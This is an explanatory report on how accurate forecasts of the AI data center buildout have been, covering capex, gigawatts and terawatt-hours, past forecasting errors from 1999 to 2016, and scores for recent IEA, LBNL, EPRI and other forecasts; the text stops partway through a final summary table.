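# How Accurate Have Industry Forecasts of the AI Data Center Buildout Been?

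## What do data center forecasts predict, and how can they be checked?

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. For decades the industry grew by hosting websites, corporate software and cloud storage. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models have bought far more specialized chips, and a single new campus can now draw as much power as a city. Utilities must decide years ahead which power plants and lines to build for such sites. Their other customers may pay for idle equipment if they overestimate demand, and the grid runs short of power if they underestimate it. Investors and AI researchers also rely on forecasts of the buildout. It is now possible to check the forecasts for 2025, and many of those for 2026, against what happened, but it is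 too early to check those for 2027 to 2030.

### Dollars, gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Forecasters predict four quantities. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. Capacity is the most power a site can supply, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One gigawatt serves about a million US homes. Peak load, also in gigawatts, is the highest power that a site or a whole grid draws in some period. Energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is power added up over time. A site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh.

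A capex forecast can be correct and still be misleading when converted into gigawatts. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the research firm BloombergNEF, puts the 2026 capex of the 14 largest listed data center operators at close to $750 billion, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025. According to *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centers, a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Dividing $750 billion by $38 billion, the 14 companies seem to be buying about 20 GW. But some of the money pays for sites that will open in 2027 or later, and some goes to things other than AI data centers. The cost per gigawatt also varies with the chips, the negotiated price and local labor.

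Capacity can be measured in three ways. IT capacity is the power a site can supply to its computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Interconnection capacity is larger still because it is the maximum power the customer asks the utility to be ready to supply, including a design margin.

The usual way to convert between the first two is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate an average PUE of 1.45 for all US data centers in 2024 and 1.145 for those serving AI equipment. These are annual averages. For capacity, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE, which allows for cooling on the hottest days. Its default is 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest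 cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. The 96 AI sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.1 GW of IT capacity, and their total capacity is 20 to 50% higher, or about 18 to 23 GW. Comparing one forecaster's IT gigawatts with another's facility gigawatts can therefore create an apparent miss of that size even when the forecasts agree.

### One conversion, step by step

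In their central case, Smith and colleagues project that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030. To turn that into gigawatts, first divide by the hours in a year:

649,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 74 GW

This is the average draw. Sites ask their utilities for much more than their average, because they want redundancy and room for maintenance. If they use half of what they request, the interconnection capacity they need is

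74 GW ÷ 0.5 ≈ 148 GW

The 50% figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because Smith and colleagues describe current use of interconnection capacity as poorly documented. At 60% use, the same energy would need about 123 GW of capacity, and at 75% about 99 GW.

A forecaster could also get capacity right and still miss energy use by a fifth. In one of their alternative cases, the AI servers that answer users' queries work harder and draw more power when idle, which raises energy use in 2030 to 782 TWh. The equipment is the same, so capacity stays at 148 GW.

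Planners can overestimate how much of their requested power data centers will use. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), written for the consultancy E3, reports that many planners assume data centers will use more than 90% of the power they request. E3 examined meter data from one large utility's territory and found that only two data centers averaged above 90% of their own reported peak, and fewer than half averaged above 80%. Peak use can also be lower than nameplate load. The California utility PG&E found that its data centers peaked at about 67% of nameplate load on average.

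### What a gigawatt means at each stage

A developer announces a project, secures a site and a power supply, builds, receives first power, and installs equipment until the site reaches full load. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025), written for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit of grid engineers, describes the paperwork utilities use to track this progress. After informal talks, the customer files an interconnection request, which starts the engineering studies. The customer then signs a letter of authorization, usually with a financial commitment, so that the utility can design and build the connection. An electric service agreement sets the terms of supply. Billing starts when the site is energized, and the utility then compares the customer's demand with what the customer had projected.

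Even a site that opens on schedule takes time to fill, a period called the ramp. According to Wilson and Meyer, the Virginia utility Dominion Energy has found that cloud companies take three to five years to ramp and multi-tenant data centers take five to seven. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, assumes by default that a data center adds 20% of its peak load each year. On that schedule, a 1 GW site energized in 2026 would draw about 200 MW in its first year and reach the full gigawatt in its fifth. A forecast that counted the full gigawatt in 2026 would be five times too high for that year, even though the site opened on time.

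Texas shows most clearly how much the stage matters, because its main grid operator, ERCOT, publishes counts for several stages. ERCOT classifies a new customer of 75 MW or more as a large load. The total in the first row comes from ERCOT's (2026) briefing to the state Senate, and the last two rows come from ERCOT's (2026) monthly overview, which defines the stages.

| What ERCOT counted, June 2026 | Gigawatts |
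|---|---|
| All large loads seeking interconnection, about 90% of them data centers | about 474 |
| Requests with no engineering studies submitted | more than 300 |
| Loads approved to energize | 8.9 |
| Power in use: each load's own highest draw that month, added up | 4.0 |

The second row comes from New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*, which describes a board meeting held when the total was slightly lower. ERCOT had only minimal information about many of those requests. The top figure is nearly six times the highest demand the whole Texas grid reached that month (82.8 GW) and about 120 times the bottom one. Even the 4.0 GW is a high estimate, since it adds peaks that different sites may have hit at different hours.

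Counts of announced projects have the same problem. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate found 5 GW under construction for that year and up to 11 GW more that had only been announced. The 2026 pipeline was therefore 5 GW or up to 16 GW, depending on whether the count includes projects that had only been announced. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that finds construction sites with a model trained on satellite images, objects that Sightline's 5 GW figure is several times too low, because the two largest hyperscalers alone exceed it. Counts of projects at the same stage can also differ if the firms know about different sites.

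Some forecasters explicitly discount announcements. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts 181 GW of proposals made in 2025 for data centers above 100 MW. The institute, which certifies data centers, expects developers to complete half of such proposals, and half of the completed sites to reach their planned power. That leaves a quarter, or about 45 GW, which would consume 198 TWh a year at 50% utilization and 317 TWh at 80%. Under these assumptions, a quarter is probably too low, because the calculation leaves out all the power used by completed sites that fall short of their plans.

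### Who forecasts, and from what evidence

Utilities base their forecasts on interconnection requests, signed contracts and any past data they have, but they treat this evidence very differently. According to Bessasparis and colleagues, AEP Ohio includes only customers with executed agreements. Georgia Power assigns each project probabilities for location, timing and size, simulates thousands of outcomes and takes the median. Dominion uses more than 11 years of data center records to model its seven largest data center customers individually and the rest as a group. Most utilities have no comparable records. Grid operators such as ERCOT combine the utilities' figures, which leads to double counting because a developer may file requests with several utilities and intend to complete only some of the projects.

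Smith and colleagues at LBNL estimate electricity use from equipment. They take shipment figures for servers and AI chips from market research firms, assume a service life (five years for AI servers in the central case), and multiply the number of machines in service by their average power draw and by PUE. Chip buyers place orders six months to two years ahead, and shipment forecasts beyond that window are especially uncertain. The method also leaves out any shortage of grid power. A utility that counts requests for power can miss a shortage of chips, because a developer can request a gigawatt without having secured the chips to use it. Because the two approaches can fail for unrelated reasons, agreement between them is more informative than agreement between two utilities.

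Consultancies, banks and market analysts mostly combine evidence gathered by others. E3 builds an inventory of individual facilities, checks it against utility data and treats publicly announced projects as a minimum for growth. Banks and equity analysts follow company accounts, spending guidance and supplier orders, and often forecast a year or two ahead. The companies know their own contracts better than outsiders do, but they also have reasons to announce large numbers, such as to attract investors or to secure power and permits.

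Trackers such as Epoch AI observe the sites, using satellite images, building and air quality permits, and company statements. Where the cooling equipment is visible, Epoch AI's staff identify the type, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, which indicates how much computing power is inside. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method can also produce large errors. An early estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 GW because the staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI generally lists only sites where construction has begun, so its outlook extends two or three years. It reports current and planned capacity separately. Fairwater Wisconsin ranks as the largest planned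 site, at 2,263 MW of IT capacity, but Epoch AI does not expect it to reach that size until 2028.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires settling its vintage, horizon and scope beforehand. The vintage is the edition of a repeated forecast, and it has to be identified by year. Wilson and Meyer note that US utilities' combined forecasts in 2022 showed peak demand growing by 24 GW, while the 2025 vintage showed 166 GW by 2030. The horizon is the time between issuing a forecast and the date it is about. It has to match when forecasts are compared, since a five-year forecast should be allowed more error than a one-year forecast. Scope covers the region, the quantity, the stage and the kind of site. For instance, LBNL's totals leave out cryptocurrency mining, while ERCOT's large loads include it.

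The score is then the actual-to-forecast ratio, which is the actual outcome divided by the forecast. If a forecaster expected 10 GW and developers opened 8 GW, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. Wilson and Meyer suggest standard measures such as mean absolute percentage error, which averages the size of the misses but doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, a distinction that matters a good deal here.

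Horizon matters so much because growth compounds. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data center electricity use grew 14% from 2023 to 2024 and 22% from 2024 to 2025. Suppose a forecaster had assumed 14% growth every year from a starting level of 100, and use instead grew 22% every year:

| Horizon | Forecast | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 114 | 122 | 1.07 |
| 3 years | 148 | 182 | 1.23 |
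| 5 years | 193 | 270 | 1.40 |

Every row has the same error in the growth rate. The forecast looks reasonable after one year, but after five years the actual value is 40% above it. The ratio of actual to forecast at horizon *h* is ((1 + actual growth) ÷ (1 + forecast growth)) raised to the power *h*.

Delays, by contrast, make a forecaster who is good at totals but bad at dates look worst at short horizons. If a company promises a 1 GW site for December 2026 and opens it at full power in June 2027, the ratio is 0 for the end of 2026 and 1 for the end of 2027.

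For forecasts that give a range, a second check is whether the outcome fell inside it. LBNL's full range for 2030, for example, is 521 to 843 TWh. Forecasters can always improve their hit rate by widening the range, so the central figure still needs to be scored separately.

Utilities have published almost no scores of this kind for large loads. In 2025, Wilson and Meyer looked for validation studies of large-load forecasts and found none, even from utilities that publish them for the rest of their load. Most utilities did not forecast large loads separately until 2023 or 2024.

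### The actuals are partly estimates

Capital spending is the most reliable of the four actual figures, because listed companies report it in their accounts. Grid operators can meter peak load, at least for the sites they have identified as data centers. Figures for capacity and energy use are less reliable than either.

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates of a site's IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a forecast for one site differs from Epoch AI's estimate by a factor of 1.2, that is therefore only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. Adding many sites together partly cancels these errors but doesn't correct for missing sites. Epoch AI estimates that its data covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%.

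National energy totals come from models. LBNL's figure of 192 TWh for 2024 uses the same calculation of shipments, power draw and PUE as its projections, and its researchers have already revised their estimates for earlier years slightly downward. An error in the starting level carries into every later ratio. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, started voluntary pilot surveys after identifying 196 companies with data centers in three regions (EIA, 2026). Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that in November the agency said no source comprehensively measures data centers' energy use, and proposed an annual survey of every US site with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, about 1,400 respondents in all. The first survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026, which would be the first year with a national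 total based on the facilities' own reports.

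## How accurate were forecasts made before the AI boom?

Analysts had been forecasting computers' electricity use for more than twenty years before ChatGPT, and their largest errors were overestimates. In 1999 the columnist Peter Huber and the analyst Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of the US grid's electricity within a decade. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Congress a five-year projection for data centers in 2007, and LBNL published one to 2020 in 2016. The outcomes in the table are estimates, because nobody metered the national totals.

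| US electricity use by | Issued | Target year | Forecast | Outcome | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digital economy (Huber and Mills) | 1999 | about 2009 | 50% of total | about 5% | about 0.1 |
| Data centers (EPA) | 2007 | 2011 | 107 TWh | about 68 TWh | 0.64 |
| Data centers (LBNL) | 2016 | 2020 | 73 TWh | about 78 TWh | 1.07 |

### Half of the grid

Mills and Lovins (1999), in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, reprint Huber and Mills's *Forbes* article and the dispute that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that a typical PC and its peripherals drew about 1,000 watts and that at least 100 million devices were on the internet. From this they calculated that these devices used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity. Including unconnected computers and chip manufacturing raised the share to 13%. They projected that it would reach half of US electricity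 within a decade, reasoning that demand for computing was growing faster than efficiency. They also believed that web traffic was doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year, but according to Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, internet traffic was doubling about once a year.

Jonathan Koomey, who led research on the subject at LBNL (Berkeley Lab) at the time, reworked the estimate with his team category by category. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, found that Mills had assumed 250 kW for each mainframe and its cooling, when 19 kW was more realistic. He had also counted each website as a separate server, although one server can host dozens of sites. These corrections, along with a figure of 200 watts for a PC, cut the estimate for the internet from 295 TWh to 36 TWh, about 1% of US electricity. The team then counted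 all office and network equipment, whether or not it was connected to the internet. Berkeley Lab (2001) put the total at 74 TWh in 1999, or 2% of US electricity. Including telephone switching and manufacturing raised the share to 3%.

Mills had some support from an EIA survey he cited, which found that computers in commercial buildings used the equivalent of 4% of US electricity in 1995, before most of the web's growth. But according to *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002), consultants at Arthur D. Little made their own count, and it supported LBNL's lower figures.

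Simple arithmetic would have shown that the forecast was implausible even if the 13% had been correct. Koomey and colleagues combined the forecast with the government's projection of total demand. For digital equipment to reach half of the grid by 2010, its electricity use would have had to grow almost 15% a year, and all other use would have had to fall by about a third while the number of households rose 12%. According to a presentation at NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. Adding the 3% that all computing used in 1999 gives the rough 5% in the table, though this counts some servers twice.

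The forecast kept spreading after LBNL corrected it. Deutsche Bank and Banc of America Securities cited its numbers in mid-2000, and Koomey knew of a large maker of power generators that considered changing its strategy because of the forecast. The journalist Robert Bryce reported that George W. Bush repeated the 8% figure in a campaign speech.

### The projections of 2007 and 2016

Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007) made EPA's projection in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, using the equipment-based method that LBNL still uses. They estimated that data centers had used 61 TWh in 2006 and would use more than 100 TWh in 2011. A U.S. Department of Energy fact sheet gives 10.7 TWh as a tenth of the 2011 figure, which implies a projection of about 107 TWh.

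Shehabi, Smith and colleagues estimate in LBNL's 2016 report that data centers used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. That implies about 68 TWh in 2011, or 64% of EPA's projection. The error is much larger for growth, which utilities build new plants to serve. EPA projected an increase of 46 TWh in five years, and the actual increase was about 7 TWh.

The 107 TWh projection assumed that efficiency would keep improving only at its recent pace. Brown and colleagues also calculated that better operation of existing equipment would cut the 2011 figure to about 84 TWh, and wider use of the best current practices to about 47 TWh. Actual use fell between those two figures. Operators did become more efficient, but the 2009 recession also cut server shipments, which none of the efficiency scenarios accounted for. Koomey, the main critic of the *Forbes* forecast, co-wrote this projection,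 which was also too high, though by far less.

The 2016 team projected that US data centers would use 73 TWh in 2020. Koomey (2026), in *New report out today*, puts their share at about 2% of US electricity that year. Total US use was roughly 3,900 TWh, so data centers used about 78 TWh, or 1.07 times the projection. But 2% could be rounded from anything between 1.5% and 2.5%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3.

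The forecast therefore held up reasonably well to its end date, but its trend did not last. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the share had reached 4.4%, or about 170 TWh, by 2023. That is 2.3 times the roughly 75 TWh expected from extending the 2016 trend.

A well-known global forecast from the same period is for 2030, so it cannot be scored yet. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015) projected that devices, networks and data centers would use 21% of the world's electricity in 2030 in its expected case, 8% in its best case and 51% in its worst. Koomey estimates that computing of all kinds used about 6% in 2024, including 1.5% for data centers. That share would have to more than triple in six years to match the expected case, while the best case is still quite plausible.

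### Why electricity use stayed flat while computing grew

Electricity use equals the amount of computing divided by the computing done per kilowatt-hour, so it stays flat if both grow at the same rate. That is roughly what happened in US data centers between 2010 and the late 2010s.

As chips improved, the computing that a machine could do per kilowatt-hour at full output doubled about every 2.6 years after 2000, according to *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025). A company that replaced its old servers with the same number of new ones could therefore do much more computing with about the same electricity. But Berkeley Lab (2016) expected the number of servers in service to grow 40% between 2010 and 2020, so better chips alone can't explain why total electricity use stayed flat.

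Companies also left fewer servers nearly idle. In 2010 the average server ran at 14% of its capacity, and an idle server still drew about 59% of its maximum power. Suppose a company has 100 such servers, and that power rises in a straight line with work:

- Each server draws 59% + (0.14 × 41%) ≈ 65% of its maximum. Together they draw as much as 65 servers at full power.
- With virtualization, software that lets one physical machine act as several, the company moves the same work onto 28 servers running at 50%.
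- Each of the 28 draws about 80% of its maximum, so together they draw as much as 22 servers at full power.

The company has cut its servers' electricity use by two thirds without buying a better chip. Newer servers also drew less power when idle, which saved more electricity.

Then companies moved their work to more efficient buildings. The 2016 team estimated a PUE of 2.0 for a server closet and 2.5 for a server room, against 1.2 for a hyperscale site. In the example, 65 units of server power in a closet need 130 units in total, while 22 units at a hyperscale site need about 27, a saving of about 80%. Nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010 went to hyperscale sites, where operators used each server more heavily and so needed fewer of them. Data storage and networks also became more efficient, because disk drive capacity grew faster than the amount of data companies stored,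 and network ports used less power.

The 2016 LBNL team calculated how much electricity data centers would have used if these operating improvements had stopped in 2010 while chips kept getting better. They would have used 60% more in 2014 than they actually did, and almost 200 TWh in 2020, which is 170% more than the team projected. Over the decade, the team expected the improvements to save about 620 TWh.

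### Why the 2016 projection missed the turn

Most of these savings can happen only once. A company that has already moved from a server closet to a hyperscale site can't repeat the move, and PUE can't fall below 1.0. Efficiency could hold electricity use flat only as long as enough computing remained at inefficient sites to move or improve. The team assumed that hyperscale sites would hold 40% of servers by 2020, up from none in 2005, which left less to gain after that.

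The team also assumed that server shipments would keep growing 3% a year, the pace since 2010. Its model sorted servers into six types by size, number of processors and whether a brand-name company made them. It had no separate type for servers built around AI chips, which draw far more power than ordinary ones. To reproduce the later growth, someone would have had to change both the number and the types of servers in the model.

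The scenarios also did not allow for faster demand. The alternative cases covered better management, best practices and a faster shift to hyperscale sites, and they lowered the 2020 figure by as much as 33 TWh. The only case above 73 TWh was a hypothetical one in which efficiency had stopped improving in 2010. This design was reasonable because the team wanted to estimate how much more electricity the industry could save, but a utility that read the range as a forecast would have seen no reason to plan for growth.

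### Utilities forecast too much for decades

The most expensive error of this kind was in forecasts of electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest. Stephen Bessasparis of E3 describes it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Demand there had grown 7% a year for two decades, doubling about every ten years. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters assumed that this growth would continue and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, began building five nuclear reactors. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend, and demand fell far short of the forecasts.

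The agency finished one of five reactors. In July 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest public bond failure in US history, and some customers in the region still pay for the abandoned plants. The completion rate doesn't measure forecast accuracy, since the poor forecast was only part of the cause of the collapse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, attributes the errors in utility forecasts of the period to "assumption drag", meaning that forecasters failed to take in new information such as slower economic growth. Long construction times made the problem worse because utilities had to commit money long before they could check the forecast. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and the most recent US nuclear expansion took nearly two decades.

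Smaller overestimates continued after 2000. Utilities and grid operators report their forecasts and actual figures to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) each year on Form 714. Koomey, Schmidt and Das combined the filings of 14 of them, which together covered about three-quarters of US generation in 2023. Between 2009 and 2023, actual generation rose slowly and the forecasts typically exceeded it.

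In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues found that several Southeastern utilities' ten-year forecasts of peak demand had consistently overestimated growth since at least 2007. Every forecast Georgia Power made from 2007 to 2016 was too high, but its forecasts from 2017 until 2023 were much closer to actual demand.

Even a modest error in the growth rate adds up over ten years. US electricity use grew 0.3% a year on average from 2005 to 2023. For a utility whose demand grew at that rate, the formula from the previous section gives these ratios:

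| Growth forecast per year | Actual-to-forecast ratio after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.93 |
| 1.5% | 0.89 |
| 2.0% | 0.85 |

Manickaraj and colleagues suspect that utilities gain from overestimates, because regulators let them recover the cost of new plants from customers. That probably contributed, but it can't fully explain the overestimates, since Georgia Power had the same incentive after 2017, when its forecasts were close. A simpler explanation is that forecasters were slow to accept that growth had stopped. Utilities also have good reason to fear underestimating demand, and grid planners would rather pay for a spare plant than cause a blackout. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's demand above planning targets, and nearly half a million people lost power.

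### Which of these errors could recur

The forecasters in Washington State and at EPA assumed that fast growth would continue, and LBNL's 2016 team assumed that slow growth would. All of them extended a recent trend past the point where it changed, and today's forecasters could make the same error. In the 2023 filings that Koomey, Schmidt and Das examined, utilities expected generation to grow about 26% by 2033, after years of almost no growth, and Georgia Power expected 75%. It is too early to score these forecasts, and the old record does not show whether they will prove too high or too low.

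The *Forbes* error is less likely to recur in the same form. Huber and Mills were wrong by a factor of four about demand at the time, before they forecast anything. LBNL's current estimates are also imperfect, but the revisions have been small. National data now support the claim that demand is growing. When Koomey and colleagues tested the *Forbes* claim against national figures, they found that US electricity use had grown more slowly from 1996 to 2000, when the internet was spreading fastest, than in the four years before. By contrast, according to Koomey, US electricity use did not grow from 2018 to 2023, then rose 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Data centers are only one cause of that growth, but the total is at least consistent with a large new load.

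The easy efficiency gains of the 2010s are also mostly gone for AI. In 2010 the average PUE was 1.89, so perfect cooling and power supply would have cut electricity use by 47%. LBNL estimates a PUE of 1.145 for AI equipment, so the same improvement would now save at most 13%. Better chips and software could still save a lot, but Koomey, Schmidt and Das write that AI researchers have so far used such gains to build more powerful models, and electricity use has gone up.

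Koomey still expects the usual forecasts to prove too high. In August 2026 he cited shortages of power equipment, uncertain financial returns and cheaper ways to train models. The record of past forecasts strongly supports his warning about naive extrapolation. It gives less support to the idea that efficiency will again offset growth, because much of the saving in the 2010s came from moving computing out of server closets and putting idle servers to use.

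## Have forecasts of national and global electricity use held up?

Forecasts of data centers' electricity use issued since 2022 have held up better than EPA's 2007 projection. Those for the United States have mostly been too low, whereas EPA's was too high. Forecasts for 2025 can now be scored, and those for 2026 can be scored provisionally. Forecasts for 2027 to 2030 can only be compared with newer forecasts for the same years.

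### How LBNL builds its forecast

LBNL's forecasts are the most useful to study because its researchers published two vintages 18 months apart, in December 2024 and June 2026. They used the same method both times and explained what they changed. They begin with the installed base, the number of machines in service:

installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

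The central case assumes that AI servers last five years, so every one running in 2030 would have shipped between 2026 and 2030. Smith and colleagues used shipment data available in November 2025, so existing orders cover only about the first two of those years. They rely on market analysts' projections for the other three.

The next step is to estimate each server's average power draw over a year. A server draws one level of power when busy and a lower one when idle. For example, an AI server with a rated (maximum) power of 10 kW might draw 70% of that when busy. LBNL assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. It also assumes that servers used for training (building a model) are busy 80% of the time, and that servers used for inference (answering users' queries) will be busy 20% of the time by 2030.

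- Training server: 10 kW × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 6.0 kW
- Inference server: 10 kW × (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 3.0 kW

An inference server uses more than half of its electricity while idle. Companies buy enough servers to handle the busiest hours, so many go unused for the rest of the day.

The researchers then multiply average power by the number of servers and by the 8,760 hours in a year, add storage and network equipment, and multiply by PUE. A thousand of these inference servers would use about 26 GWh a year, or 30 GWh at a PUE of 1.14.

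The forecast is sensitive to how busy servers are, but operators publish very little data on this. If the inference server were busy 30% of the time and used 30% of its rated power when idle, its average power draw would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 kW. The alternative case based on this change puts total use in 2030 a fifth higher. Some industry experts said idle power could reach 50% of rated power, while a hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed the forecast's figure of 20%.

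### What changed between the two vintages

| US data center electricity use | December 2024 vintage | June 2026 vintage |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | about 168 TWh |
| 2024 | a range, with 192 TWh near the low end | 192 TWh |
| 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 464 TWh |
| 2030 | no forecast | 649 TWh (521–843) |

Shehabi and colleagues' first forecast gave a range with no central figure, implying growth of roughly 13 to 27% a year from 2023 to 2028. Later estimates put growth at 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, so electricity use started near the bottom of the range and then moved up within it. The new figure for 2028 is just above the midpoint of the original range for that year.

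Two revisions lowered the estimate for 2024. Market research firms reduced their counts of the graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) shipped in 2023 and 2024. LBNL also concluded that inference servers are much less busy than the 40% it assumed in its first estimate.

Other revisions raised the forecast. The team added custom AI chips (application-specific integrated circuits, or ASICs), such as those Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. It also allowed for newer chips that draw more power, and its supplier of server data now forecasts 20% more total server shipments in 2028 than before. The 2028 figure stayed near the middle of the old range partly because the upward and downward revisions offset each other, so its agreement with the earlier forecast is weaker evidence for the model than it looks.

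The new range also looks too narrow. The top of the old range, for a date four years away, was 1.78 times the bottom. The new range is for a date more than four years away, but its top is only 1.62 times its bottom. Smith and colleagues no longer vary PUE or the power busy servers draw, because they now have measurements or simulations of both. Their low case reduces chip shipments by only 15%, although one of their suppliers had just cut its own forecast by far more.

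### Fewer chips, more revenue

That supplier is the International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm whose forecasts of AI chip shipments LBNL buys. LBNL has four editions of these forecasts, from fall 2023 to December 2025. IDC cut its forecasts of GPU and ASIC shipments in 2030 by as much as half in recent editions. Even after the cut, Smith and colleagues expect AI chip shipments to grow from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. Yet IDC raised its revenue forecast substantially between mid-2025 and December 2025.

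Both changes can be right because IDC forecasts revenue first, then divides by an average price to get the number of chips. Suppose it expects $100 billion of sales. At $25,000 each, that is 4 million chips. If Nvidia switches to a chip that is twice as large and costs $50,000, the same revenue buys only 2 million, but the total area of silicon and the power it draws barely change. IDC's analysts told LBNL that they count future high-end GPUs as equivalents of a current Nvidia model, the B300, based on how much silicon they contain. This makes sense because the supply of silicon limits production, and power rises with the size of the chip.

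A fall in the number of chips is therefore poor evidence that electricity use will be lower. Revenue is also an imperfect guide, since a chipmaker can raise prices without selling more silicon.

Forecasts for custom chips (ASICs) are even less certain, because the companies that use them rarely disclose how many they install. Another research firm, Omdia, forecasts many more ASICs than IDC, though it may be counting some that are not for AI. IDC and LBNL's central case both use the global total of ASICs as the US figure. Google runs some of these chips in the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Taiwan, so this assumption overstates US use by an unknown amount.

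### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026, scored

In a widely cited January 2024 forecast, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expected data centers, AI and cryptocurrencies to use 620 to 1,050 TWh worldwide in 2026, up from 460 TWh in 2022, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). The base case was just over 800 TWh.

The forecast is hard to score because the IEA's later figures leave out cryptocurrencies. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) put data center use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. Similar growth would bring it to about 560 TWh in 2026. Cryptocurrencies would then have to use about 240 TWh for the total to match the base case, but only 60 TWh for it to reach the bottom of the range. The total will probably fall inside the range but below the base case.

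In July 2024 the IEA forecast that data centers, excluding cryptocurrencies, would use 1.5 to 3% of the world's electricity in 2026 (Jones, 2024, *Data centres' energy demand is increasing finds IEA*). According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the world used 28,600 TWh in 2025 and will use 3.6% more in 2026. On those figures, data centers' share will be about 1.9%, which is inside the forecast range but below its midpoint.

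The January 2024 forecast for the European Union was much further off. S&P Global reported that the IEA expected data centers there to use 150 TWh in 2026, an increase of 50%. The IEA's next major outlook, *Energy demand from AI*, published in April 2025, projected that Europe would add a little over 45 TWh by 2030, 70% more than in 2024. That implies only about 65 TWh in 2024 and less than 80 TWh in 2026, about half of the earlier forecast. The IEA may have changed what it counts, but most of the miss comes from the starting level of about 100 TWh that it had assumed for 2022.

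The April 2025 outlook has been much more accurate so far. The IEA expected data center use worldwide to grow about 15% a year, from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. Steady growth at that rate gives 477 TWh for 2025, close to the IEA's later estimate of 485 TWh. But this is a weak test, because the forecast was made less than a year ahead and the IEA based both figures on server shipment data, so an error in the method would affect both.

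Forecasts for the United States were too low. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for utilities, published four scenarios in May 2024, in which data center electricity use grew by 3.7% to 15% a year from 2023 to 2030. In the highest, it rose from 152 TWh in 2023 to 403 TWh in 2030, according to Energy Central. Steady growth at 15% gives 201 TWh in 2025, but Smith and colleagues' figures imply that actual use was 234 TWh. About two-thirds of that gap came from EPRI's starting level being too low, and the rest from faster growth. Actual use in 2025 was also above the 196 TWh that the lowest scenario gave for 2030.

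451 Research, a market research group within S&P Global, also underestimated demand, only six months ahead. In June 2025 it forecast that US data centers would need 58 GW of grid power at the end of that year. Its later estimate was 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). Both figures include cryptocurrency mining.

White & Case (2025), a law firm, reprints an August 2025 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey of electricity use by US data centers. The chart is labeled in terawatt-hours, but 5.2 TWh in 2025 would be about a fortieth of their actual use. The numbers make sense only as percentages of US electricity, rising from 5.2% in 2025 to 6.5% in 2026 and 11.7% in 2030. LBNL's estimate for 2025 works out at about 5.6%.

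| Forecast, by date issued | Target | Forecast | Latest estimate | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, European Union, January 2024 | 2026 | 150 TWh | under 80 TWh (provisional) | about 0.5 |
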